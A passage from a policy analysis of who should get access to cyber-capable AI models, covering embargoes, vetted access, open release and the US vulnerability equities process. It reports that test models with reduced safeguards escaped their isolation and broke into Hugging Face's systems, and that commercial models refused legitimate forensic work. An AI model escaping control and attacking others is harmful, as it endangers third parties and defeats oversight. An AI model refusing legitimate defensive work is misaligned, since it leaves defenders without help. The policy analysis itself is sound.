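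1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and build and test a fix. They also use advanced models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Affected organisations get early notice. A distributor might adapt the fix for an older release, a hosting company might test a temporary protection, and a security firm might write firewall rules that block attacks.
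3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan are firm, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the fix comes out, the responders publish guidance and keep helping operators to install it.

OpenAI proposed three tests for deciding whom to tell about a vulnerability early. Responders would ask whether an organisation is in a position to protect other people, how much time it would need to prepare, and whether it can keep the details safe. Organisations in similar positions would face the same tests, and the maintainers would have the final say.

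The plan closely follows an established custom in open-source software. Many people get open-source programs from distributors, which are companies or volunteer groups that package them with other software, rather than directly from the maintainers. If the maintainers published a fix without warning, attackers could study it while distributors were still preparing their own versions. Maintainers therefore often tell distributors about a serious flaw under embargo, so that the packages are ready when the flaw becomes public. OpenAI kept the private notice and the maintainers' authority, and added hosting companies, security firms and governments to those notified.

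The three tests can conflict. A hospital group may need weeks to install an update, which is a reason to tell it early, but it may have nobody who can safely handle the details. The plan partly solves this by giving each participant only what its job requires. Some would learn only which traces an attack leaves in network logs, while others would receive a working exploit. A cloud provider can also protect customers who have not been told about the flaw. But as OpenAI conceded, "Even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", so every extra recipient adds some risk.

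Responders would revisit the timetable if attackers began using the flaw, if details leaked, if a public patch revealed the flaw, or if stalled repairs increased the danger to users. The last condition partly replaces a disclosure deadline, but it is weaker because a slow maintainer does not face a known date. OpenAI has asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long the secret period should last and how to weigh notifying many people early against the risk of leaks.

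Anthropic used something like the protective-role test when it chose Glasswing members that build or maintain critical software. Discretion matters even more for access to a model than for notice of a flaw, because someone with a cyber-capable model can keep finding flaws that nobody else knows about. A distributor under embargo learns about one flaw, which stays secret only until the fix appears.

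### Control that publication does not allow

Nobody can take back the details of a flaw after publishing them, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can log what people do with it, limit what they may ask and withdraw their access. OpenAI included such controls in its April plan for defenders. The company wanted to be able to tighten restrictions or revoke access if it detected misuse, Help Net Security reported in *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026).

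Restricted access lets an AI developer examine a suspicious series of requests and cut the user off partway through, which is an advantage over both an embargo and full disclosure. Under an embargo, maintainers who have told a distributor about a flaw can exclude that distributor from future notices, but they usually cannot watch what it does with the details. An AI developer still cannot make a user forget a flaw that the model has already found, or see what happens to an exploit that the user has copied elsewhere.

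Developers can also lose control of a model in ways that vetting customers does not prevent. During OpenAI's internal cyber tests, models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls that isolated them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI cited the incident in its October blueprint as a reason for stronger security standards across the industry.

Restriction has other drawbacks, several of which Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge. It delays the benefits of new models, divides organisations into AI haves and have-nots, and makes it hard for outsiders to verify a developer's claims about what its model can do. Schneier made a similar complaint in 2001 about vendors' fixes.

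### A short window and several ways to end it

The companies that restrict their models do not claim that defenders' advantage will last. OpenAI described it in the blueprint as "meaningful but potentially temporary". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that after OpenAI began limiting its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders, other companies released open-weight models only a few months behind the best ones. Ee and Kraprayoon put the usual lag at about eight months.

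In April, Help Net Security quoted Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that malicious groups "don’t need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm", which may be a bigger problem for the argument. Restricting the best model cannot prevent attacks that weaker models already make possible, so it can help only with the flaws and exploits that weaker models miss. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the best model's advantage can be large, since GPT-6 Astra broke through a hardened network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to breach in every attempt.

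OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* explains that defenders can give AI agents direct access to their own code and use better models than the open-weight ones attackers can get. The lead in models is temporary, but even after attackers catch up, a company that keeps its code private can search it more easily than an outsider can. Brockman also hopes that AI will eventually write much more secure software and prove mathematically that important programs are safe. Those changes would help defenders for much longer than a few months, but most software in use today was written without them.

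Anthropic wrote in April that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months. On that estimate, attackers will catch up before defenders have finished. The case for restriction therefore depends on defenders repairing the most dangerous flaws first. Supporters also have to explain when the restriction should end if the work is unfinished.

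Anthropic made general release depend on adequate safeguards. An article in Just Security argued that this strategy works only if every model with comparable cyber capabilities has safeguards, including Chinese open models, which would take regulation and negotiation. Ee and Kraprayoon put more weight on whether hospitals, utilities and other vulnerable organisations have the tools and staff to defend themselves.

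OpenAI prefers to widen access gradually. In April it wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that cyber capabilities "should reach defenders broadly", with more access for users who had earned more trust. In June, at the Trump administration's request, it limited GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved. It said this process should not become "the long-term default" and that it expected broader availability within weeks, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with few resources, starting in the United States and giving priority to operators of essential services such as water and electricity.

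These conditions could arrive at very different times. Attackers might get a comparable open-weight model while safeguards still block a lot of legitimate work and hospitals are still unprepared. Restricting the older model would then do little to stop attackers and would keep a useful tool from defenders. If the purpose of restricted access is to give defenders a head start, a developer should loosen the restrictions on each model as attackers gain similar capabilities, and keep the tightest restrictions for its newest model. OpenAI's Daybreak tiers already work roughly like this.

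Under such a system, some model is always restricted, and the developer decides when each one stops being dangerous enough to hold back. A software vendor facing a disclosure deadline knows when secrecy will end, but Anthropic's April announcement gave excluded defenders no date for the end of the restriction. It did suggest that an independent body of companies and public institutions might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing.

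## The case for releasing the models widely

In June 2026, when Project Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools. People who favour wide release speak mainly for the defenders outside the project. They argue that attackers will get capable models whatever the developers decide, so restricting release mostly keeps the models from defenders.

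Some advocates of wide release want developers to sell their best models to the public, with safeguards that block less security work. Others want open-weight models that defenders can run without anyone's approval. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, argued in *Beyond model restrictions* (2026) that the US government should help defenders get and use both closed and open models instead of restricting the models.

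### From published exploits to open models

The argument for wide release comes from the case for full disclosure of software flaws. Schneier defended publication in 2001 partly because attackers often knew of a flaw before its vendor did, so secrecy mainly kept the information from users. Many researchers came to apply the same reasoning to tools. The security firm SpecterOps (2026) gave the example of BloodHound, a program that maps how an intruder could move through a company's network by using one account's permissions to reach another. Defenders could use it to see the same routes as attackers and decide which ones to close.

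SpecterOps told this history to explain why it signed an open letter in which OpenAI called for giving more defenders access to cyber-capable AI. OpenAI vets the users of its strongest cyber models, so SpecterOps's support shows that people in the open-tools tradition do not always demand unrestricted release.

Hugging Face, which hosts open models and data for other developers, goes further in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), published two weeks after Glasswing began. The paper attributes Mythos Preview's success to the whole system Anthropic used, which combined a strong model with a lot of computing power and software for finding and patching flaws. Other groups can assemble similar systems, perhaps around smaller models. Keeping source code private also protects less than it once did, because AI can increasingly help people work out how a program functions from its compiled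 form. The company argues that if attackers can get the capability anyway, open models at least stop it from being concentrated in a few rich organisations.

If cheap systems built on widely available models come close to Mythos, as Aspen Digital suggested by citing researchers who had reproduced some of its findings, then restricting Mythos hinders attackers little. But it also hinders excluded defenders little, since they can use the same cheap systems. Restriction hurts defenders more than attackers only if attackers are better at using these substitutes. That is plausible, because a criminal group can spend weeks building a system around an open model and a hospital with two IT staff cannot. But the same hospital would struggle to use Mythos too, so wide release would help it only if somebody also supplied a finished tool or skilled people.

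Aspen Digital largely accepts this. It wants the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, to publish a catalogue of useful models and tools, along with worked examples and training. It warned that without people who can check the output, a programme that hands out models "delivers noise without signal".

### Defenders outside the circle

By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak. If the "hundreds of thousands" of defenders who need such tools number only 200,000, that is 1% of them. Glasswing's membership in June was 0.1% of the same total.

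For some kinds of work, these percentages exaggerate the problem. When Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, and Anthropic chose its partners with that in mind. But nobody at Apple will examine the billing software that a water company wrote for itself, or notice that a contractor's account there has too many permissions. The water company has to find those weaknesses itself or hire someone who can. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the intruder got in through the company's own data-processing system and then, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, used ordinary misconfigurations to reach its production database. Giving the makers of shared software a head start doesn't help with weaknesses that exist on only one network, so the case for wide access is strongest there.

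Just Security predicted that schools, hospitals and utilities excluded from early access to the best models might move in large numbers to cloud and other services run by the few companies that have it. This could make them safer, because a large provider can patch systems for all its customers at once, but it would also make a mistake at one provider far more damaging. Governments face a similar dependence. Most of the early Glasswing members were American, and European allies questioned why a private US company was making decisions that affected their national security.

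Developers have tried to reach smaller organisations through security firms, which may increase concentration. In August, OpenAI began letting companies such as IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco build its cyber models into their products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By early September, OpenAI counted more than 35 such products and services. A hospital that buys one gets some of the benefit of a restricted model without qualifying for it. But a start-up that wants to compete with the seller first needs the developer's approval. Saxe's *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* made a related objection, that release limits and stricter guardrails make it harder for start-ups and independent researchers to innovate for defenders.

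### Refused requests and withdrawn access

Releasing a model widely doesn't help defenders much if the model refuses their work. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, IBM security researcher Valentina Palmiotti complained that it rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post (*Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions affected is consistent with her complaint, because it covers all users, and the refusals fall mainly on the few who do security work.

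Better engineering may not produce safeguards that stop attackers without also hindering defenders. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said that any fix for the weakness reported in Fable's safeguards would make the model less useful to defenders (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). A defender confirming that a flaw is real often needs the same output as an attacker, and the text of the request may not show which of them sent it.

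The law could make developers even more cautious. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills in seven US states, including four that are already law. None of them restricts security researchers or protects authorised research that uses an AI model. Disclose.io infers that a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request. Connecticut's law partly avoids the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without or beyond authorisation, which excludes authorised tests.

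Defenders can also lose a model they already rely on. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, wrote to the administration asking it to reverse them. The group argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, and that other leading models had the same weakness Amazon researchers had reported in Fable (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). More than 100 people eventually signed the letter, including at least 26 current and former security chiefs (SC Media, *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

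An administrative mistake can have the same effect on a smaller scale. In August, an error at OpenAI disrupted some users' Daybreak Blue access. The company apologised and asked them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. One user wrote in the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that he had held approved access for over a month, lost it because of the error, and was then found ineligible.

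These cases support open-weight release more than general sale, because nobody can switch off a model that a defender has already downloaded. Fable 5 was on general sale, and its users still lost access overnight.

### The forensic refusals at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face ran into both problems, refusals and dependence on outside providers, during an intrusion. An AI agent had broken into its systems over a weekend, stolen credentials and moved between several internal computer clusters. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and staff then had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

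Hugging Face's team first tried leading commercial models. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

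Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

The incident is good evidence for the narrower claim that safeguards on commercial models blocked legitimate emergency work at a technically skilled company, and that a model the company controlled did the work instead. Hugging Face advises choosing and testing such a model before an attack.

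Hugging Face's experience is much weaker evidence for releasing the most capable models to everyone. Reading an attacker's log does not require the ability to find zero-days or write new exploits, and the model that succeeded was an open one some months behind the best. Commercial developers could therefore fix much of the problem by permitting forensic work while keeping their limits on attack. Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". In its report, the company did not say how much time it lost to the refusals.

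Five days after that report, OpenAI revealed that the intruder had been its own escaped test models. Hugging Face had correctly written that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy", but had not expected this explanation. Supporters of restriction argue that the incident shows what such models can do with reduced safeguards, and that this is a reason not to give everyone that version.

### Whether more users find more flaws

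Supporters of wide release also expect more users to examine more software, including obscure programs that no Glasswing member would choose. Aspen Digital noted that a researcher had already used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in mid-July, to find new flaws.

More users may also reveal more ways to misuse a model. Three days after Fable 5's public release, the government acted on reports of a way round its cyber safeguards. A developer that hosts its own model can study such attempts and improve its defences, but it learns much less from an open-weight release because it cannot monitor or fix the copies.

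More reports do not always mean more fixes. In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bug bounty after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Better models might produce fewer false reports, but even Mythos Preview's output needed a lot of sorting. Aspen Digital reported that by May a search of open-source projects had produced about 23,000 possible flaws, of which 1,587 had been confirmed as real and serious. The many-users argument is strongest for people searching software they know and can repair, and weak for strangers who send unchecked results to volunteer maintainers.

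### Verification as a reply

Supporters of restriction answer that a developer can widen access without giving it to everyone. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI rejected limiting models to "a very small number of approved partners", because "Attackers will not wait", and proposed vetting many more defenders instead. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Glasswing as a temporary head start. Access widened from about 50 organisations in April to individual applicants by October.

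Anthropic's published waiting times are short for basic defensive work and longer for anything closer to attack.

| Application to Anthropic | Target for a decision |
|---|---|
| Defense Access | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | No set target |
| Service or product for customers | About one week |

Some applicants have waited much less. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and approved within three hours. These targets and OpenAI's count of 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were published without the number of applications or refusals, so outsiders cannot calculate an approval rate. In *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and that approved users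 might still find legitimate work blocked.

Supporters of wide release reply that vetting reaches only people who apply, and most defenders never will. A small utility may not know the programme exists. If it does apply as an organisation, it must confirm that its staff use multi-factor login and replace their access keys at least every seven days, and Anthropic will tighten both rules on 15 December. AppSec Santa had the impression that early approvals favoured people with published work and a link to a known organisation, but many competent administrators have never published anything. Anthropic now asks individuals applying for its lowest tier mainly for identification and a description of their work, so this objection applies more to the higher tiers.

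Verification also has to be completed before an emergency if it is to help in one. The intruder was inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to Aspen Digital, and a company that applied on discovering such an attack could wait almost that long for an answer. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* points out that Hugging Face fitted neither of Glasswing's categories, cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure, so it had access only to Fable 5 when the attack came. OpenAI has since invited Hugging Face into its own programme, but that does not help the next company to be attacked.

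Open weights would reach all these defenders, but they would reach attackers too. Stokel-Walker (2026) found, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July that were labelled as having had their safeguards removed. George Kurtz, the head of CrowdStrike, complained that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Both Kurtz and Delangue have an interest in the debate, since Kurtz sells security products and belongs to Glasswing, and Delangue's business depends on open models. Artzi (2026) argued in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow.

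There is less reason to restrict capabilities that existing open models already have. There is also less reason to release the newest models openly, because defenders who need a backup that nobody can withdraw can use an existing open model. Excluded defenders still lack the best model's ability to find flaws in their own systems. Developers could give them much of that ability through hosted access with lighter checks, and could still cut off a user who turned out to be an attacker.

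## The case for public rules or government review of access

Even light vetting leaves the developer to decide who counts as a defender, what proof is enough and when a restriction ends. Some critics think no private company should make those decisions alone. They also oppose leaving access to the market, because a developer that sells to every paying customer bears little of the damage when one of them uses the model to break into a hospital's network.

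A standards body or an agency could publish rules for all developers and let companies apply them, or officials could review each model and approve its release or its list of users. The United States moved quickly towards review in 2026 but published few rules for it.

### Responsible Advanced Access

"Responsible Advanced Access," which Aspen Digital published, makes the case for public rules. Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at the cable and internet company Comcast wrote it, and the views are theirs, not the Aspen Institute's. They start from the history of coordinated disclosure, where researchers and vendors stopped fighting over each flaw once they had predictable steps to follow. Those steps could be public while the flaws stayed secret. They argue that developers could likewise keep a model closed and still publish the rules for early access.

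The group sees three risks in letting each developer choose privately who gets access. The first is gaps in coverage. Phone networks, power grids, factories and banks all run different software, and no AI company knows enough about all of them to notice which sector it has left out. The second is distorted competition. A company with early access can offer its customers better security than a rival without it, and the rival cannot tell whether the developer judged it unimportant, judged it risky or didn't know anybody there. The third is that developers, without coordination, will release capabilities faster than defenders can absorb the findings.

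The events of 2026 most strongly support the worry about coverage, because Hugging Face fell outside Glasswing's categories. The evidence on competition is weaker. Anthropic's launch partners included one large American bank, JPMorganChase, but nobody has shown that customers moved their money as a result.

Any set of public rules, according to the Comcast group, must answer five questions.

| Question | The group's answer |
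|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Organisations whose disruption would harm national security, the economy or public safety, and those whose technology is likely to yield useful findings |
| What must participants do? | Handle the model securely, test in a structured way, share lessons promptly and coordinate with their peers |
| How does access widen? | In phases, so that defenders can sort findings and start repairs before the capability spreads |
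| Who convenes and coordinates? | Existing bodies, such as a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, the agencies responsible for each sector, or meetings led by the standards institute NIST |
| Who defines the rules? | No particular body; the rules should cover permitted uses, misuse, enforcement and penalties |

The answer to the last question is the weakest. It describes what the rules should contain but not who would write them, and developers, operators and officials are most likely to disagree about that. Comcast has its own stake, since a large network operator would qualify easily under the first answer, while an independent researcher who finds flaws in obscure software would find it harder. Garg has also led a working group of the advisory committee that the paper suggests as a convener.

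The group also says that its plan needs neither heavy regulation nor licensing. Coordinated disclosure spread without much of either, but finders could pressure vendors who ignored the custom by publishing the vulnerability. A water company denied access to a model has no comparable way to pressure the developer. Voluntary access rules would therefore need another source of pressure, such as government contracts, and governments that supply it will expect a say in the rules.

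### How the US government decides what to do with a flaw

Governments make a similar decision when an agency discovers a zero-day and must either tell the vendor or keep the flaw for its own use. In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks into foreign systems and helps protect American ones, used to make that choice for the agency's discoveries. The government had no procedure for weighing the interests of different agencies until 2010, according to OODA Loop, a security and technology publication.

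The procedure that followed is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which an "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The White House released its full unclassified charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, in November 2017. The process applies to flaws that are both newly discovered and not publicly known, and the charter sets out who must do what and how quickly.

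| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agency that has the flaw reports it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or restricting it | As soon as practicable |
| Notification | The secretariat tells the other agencies | One business day |
| Response | Agencies with a stake say whether they agree | Five business days |
| Discussion | Agencies that disagree try to settle the matter | Seven business days |
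| Decision | The review board decides by consensus, or by majority vote if it must | Monthly meetings, sooner if urgent |
| Appeal | An agency that loses can take the case to the National Security Council | No fixed limit |
| Follow-up | The government tells the vendor, or keeps the flaw and reconsiders it | Seven business days if possible; yearly review |

Ten bodies sit on the Equities Review Board: the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA. The NSA and the military's Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department, and the FBI through Justice. Commerce, Energy and Treasury have no large hacking operations, so they mostly stand to gain when flaws are fixed. The NSA runs the secretariat, which receives submissions and keeps records,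 and a White House official directs the process.

The board weighs four groups of considerations. The defensive ones include how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and whether the vendor would fix it. Members weigh these against how useful the flaw is for intelligence, policing or military operations, and whether the agency could get the same information another way. They also consider how relations with industry and with other countries would change if people learned that the government had known about the flaw.

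One defensive question members have to answer is whether enough users will install the fix to outweigh the harm of showing attackers where the flaw was. This question applies almost unchanged to AI models, because anyone deciding whether to release a cyber-capable model must also weigh what defenders will do with new information against what attackers will do with it.

The government should tell the vendor about a flaw unless it can demonstrate an overriding interest in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The board can also choose something in between, such as telling users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, warning allied governments in secret, or limiting how government agencies use the flaw.

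The exceptions are harder to assess. Agreements with foreign partners or private suppliers, and some sensitive operations, can keep a flaw from going before the board. The agency that holds the flaw then reports it to the board's chair under rules in a classified annex. An agreement with a supplier kept a flaw out of review in 2016, when the FBI paid an outside company to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. The FBI said it could not submit the flaw because it had bought the use of a tool and not the technical details.

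The charter relies on an annual report for outside scrutiny. The secretariat must write it at the lowest possible classification and include at least an unclassified summary, but sending the report to Congress is optional.

### From Heartbleed to WannaCry

Officials had begun explaining the process in public three years earlier. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt traffic. The flaw let attackers read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for about two years and had used it. The government denied the report.

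Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, responded that month in a blog post, writing that a huge stockpile of secret flaws would not serve national security, but that giving up their use altogether would mean losing valuable intelligence. He listed nine questions he asked when an agency wanted to keep a flaw secret. Several concerned the danger to the public, and others concerned how badly the agency needed the intelligence, whether it could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it, and whether it would notice if somebody else was exploiting it. The post was the clearest public account of the process until the charter, but it was not binding.

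The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The figure did not show how long the agency had used them first. Jason Healey, a scholar at Columbia University, later tried to estimate the remaining stockpile from interviews, public documents and budgets. Fortune (2016) reported that he told a hacker conference the NSA probably held dozens of flaws, while most of the audience had guessed hundreds. Healey had also expected hundreds, and he had only moderate confidence in his estimate.

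Ari Schwartz and Robert Knake, who had both worked on cyber policy at the White House, called for firmer rules in a 2016 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center. They wanted an executive order to make permanent the government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, along with published criteria, regular review of every flaw the government kept secret, and annual public totals. They also wanted agencies to stop signing contracts that prevented them from disclosing flaws they had bought. Finally, they proposed moving the secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security, so that the NSA, whose main work included hacking, would no longer run a process meant to restrain it.

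CyberSecPolitics (2016), a blog sceptical of the process, replied that the pair had oversimplified. It argued that weighing one flaw against another requires a coherent national cyber strategy, which it doubted the country had. The objection has some force, because a board can count the companies that use a product but cannot value lost intelligence unless somebody has decided which intelligence matters most. However, it is a reason to give the board better guidance, and a single agency deciding alone would lack the same strategy.

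EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, was much stronger evidence against the process. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used the exploit for more than five years, and that staff had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. The NSA warned the company only after learning that somebody had stolen the exploit. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

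On 12 May attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files for ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to turn patients away. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June a second worm, NotPetya, used the same exploit and caused damage that the White House estimated at more than $10 billion.

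WannaCry struck 59 days after the fix came out, so early disclosure would not have saved everyone. Still, organisations would have been better prepared with five years to update or replace their computers than with two months. Keeping the flaw secret also exposed users to the risk that someone would steal it. An agency can easily underrate that risk, even if its staff judge correctly that nobody else is likely to find the flaw on their own.

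The Washington Times (2017) reported that the government released the charter six months after WannaCry, as concern grew over the loss of government hacking tools. The charter adopted part of what Schwartz and Knake had asked for. It made the criteria and the list of members public, but the NSA still ran the secretariat, and agreements with suppliers could still keep flaws from reaching the board.

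### Thirty-nine disclosures

In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, and let the company publicly credit it for the discovery. Many people praised the agency for choosing defence, but OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* used the case to question the process behind the decision. One well-chosen disclosure shows that the NSA sometimes gives up a valuable flaw, but not how often it does so.

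The annual reports should have answered that question, but Third Way, a think tank in Washington, found that the government had released none of the required unclassified summaries. It also found that only the two congressional intelligence committees had reviewed the decisions, in closed sessions. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process and Threat Modeling* complained that people without a security clearance had to rely on assurances that the officials in charge were good people.

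The first count became public in early 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden released a one-page government document. According to the document, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten of them had already been through the process in an earlier year, which suggests that the yearly review sometimes leads to the disclosure of flaws that agencies had kept secret.

The document did not give the number of flaws that agencies kept, so readers can't tell what share the 39 represent. If agencies kept four, they disclosed about 91%, in line with the NSA's old figure. If they kept 40, they disclosed about half. A trivial flaw and another EternalBlue would also each count as one. Outsiders can now check that the process operates, which they could not do in 2014, but they still can't check whether it follows its own default.

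### States that require reports, and states without a process

China's rules send information in the opposite direction, from companies to the government. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. Researchers may not publish details before a fix is available unless the authorities agree, and they may not share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

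Within months, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported a vulnerability to the government. Its engineers had found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used open-source component, and told the project's maintainers in the United States, as the standards of coordinated disclosure call for. The ministry expected the company to report it to the government also.

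American researchers later traced how the ministry shares reports with bodies connected to China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more zero-days. It inferred this from a rise in attacks, so the link is plausible but unproven. Still, a state that sees every report before users have a fix can attack them in the meantime.

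In both China and the United States, officials learn about unfixed flaws that government agencies might exploit. The Chinese rule requires vendors to report flaws to the state, whereas the American process requires agencies to consider telling vendors about the flaws they know of. A government that asked AI developers to hand over the flaws their models found would move closer to the Chinese system unless it also limited how its agencies could use those flaws.

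Many countries have no public process of either kind. When the American charter came out, RAND's *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities* (2017) warned that several governments were probably finding, keeping and exploiting zero-days without weighing the consequences. Britain published an account of its own process in 2018. But one country's restraint doesn't protect its citizens from flaws that other governments already hold, and any national review of AI models has the same limit.

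### More flaws than a board can discuss

The equities process was designed for a small number of rare flaws, each of which merited a meeting. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argued that the United States must change how it decides which flaws to keep for offensive operations because AI will find so many, and called for "moving beyond" the present process. Daniel's support is notable because he once ran the process and publicly defended it.

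Hendrix and Faler (2026) noted in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Companies and independent researchers found most of these, and the board never had to consider them. But the agencies can use the same models, and will presumably find more flaws too.

The process would fail if the board received more cases than it could discuss. Suppose, for illustration, that agencies find 6,000 flaws a year and the board can discuss 25 at each monthly meeting, or 300 a year. If the agencies settle 95% of cases among themselves, the board can discuss the other 300. If they settle only 90%, the board receives 600 cases, and the backlog grows by 300 every year. Nobody tells the vendor while a case waits, so a backlog affects users in the same way as a decision to keep the flaw secret.

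Project Zero dealt with a similar overload by setting a fixed disclosure deadline and giving up most case-by-case negotiation. The government could similarly disclose every flaw automatically after a set number of days unless the board voted to keep it secret. It could also set rules for whole categories in advance, such as always disclosing flaws in hospital equipment or basic internet software. Agencies would lose some useful exploits under such rules, but board members would have time for the few difficult cases.

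The strongest reason to shift the default further is rediscovery. An agency may keep a flaw secret because it expects nobody else to find it. RAND's study of zero-day stockpiles gave that expectation some support, but it predates cyber-capable models. If an agency finds a flaw with a model that other people can use, or will be able to use in a few months, keeping the flaw secret is less useful and endangers more people.

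Other reformers have focused on who sits on the board and how long it can withhold a flaw. War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, listed calls for private-sector members, agreed assessment standards, shorter retention periods and more frequent reassessment. Private members would help with questions about how a product is used, but those who worked for a vendor would learn of flaws in their competitors' products. More frequent reassessment would add to the workload unless the agencies automated the process.

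Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) carries the summary of an article that calls for a national and international effort by governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency teams to coordinate disclosure. The US government began building a similar system in June 2026, along with a separate one for reviewing AI models.

### Review without published rules

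Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the restrictions on foreign nationals that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did so under export controls, which were written mainly to stop sensitive goods and technology from leaving the country.

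Commerce eased the restrictions in stages. On 27 June it cleared Mythos 5 for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" while Fable 5 stayed blocked, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the security-research group disclose.io. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Mythos 5, the version with fewer cyber safeguards, therefore returned first. This makes sense if officials trusted vetted users more than safeguards that researchers had just reported a way to bypass.

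Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked for limits on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed on 26 June. The model had scored 96.7% on OpenAI's internal test of cyberattacks. *Policy Pulse* pointed out that the defenders who got early access did not include independent researchers or the people who run disclosure programmes.

Supporters of government review can cite parts of this record. Officials acted within days of hearing about a weakness in the safeguards, whereas a legislature would have needed months. They reversed the decision in under three weeks when security chiefs objected. A developer that had just started selling a product would have found it harder to withdraw.

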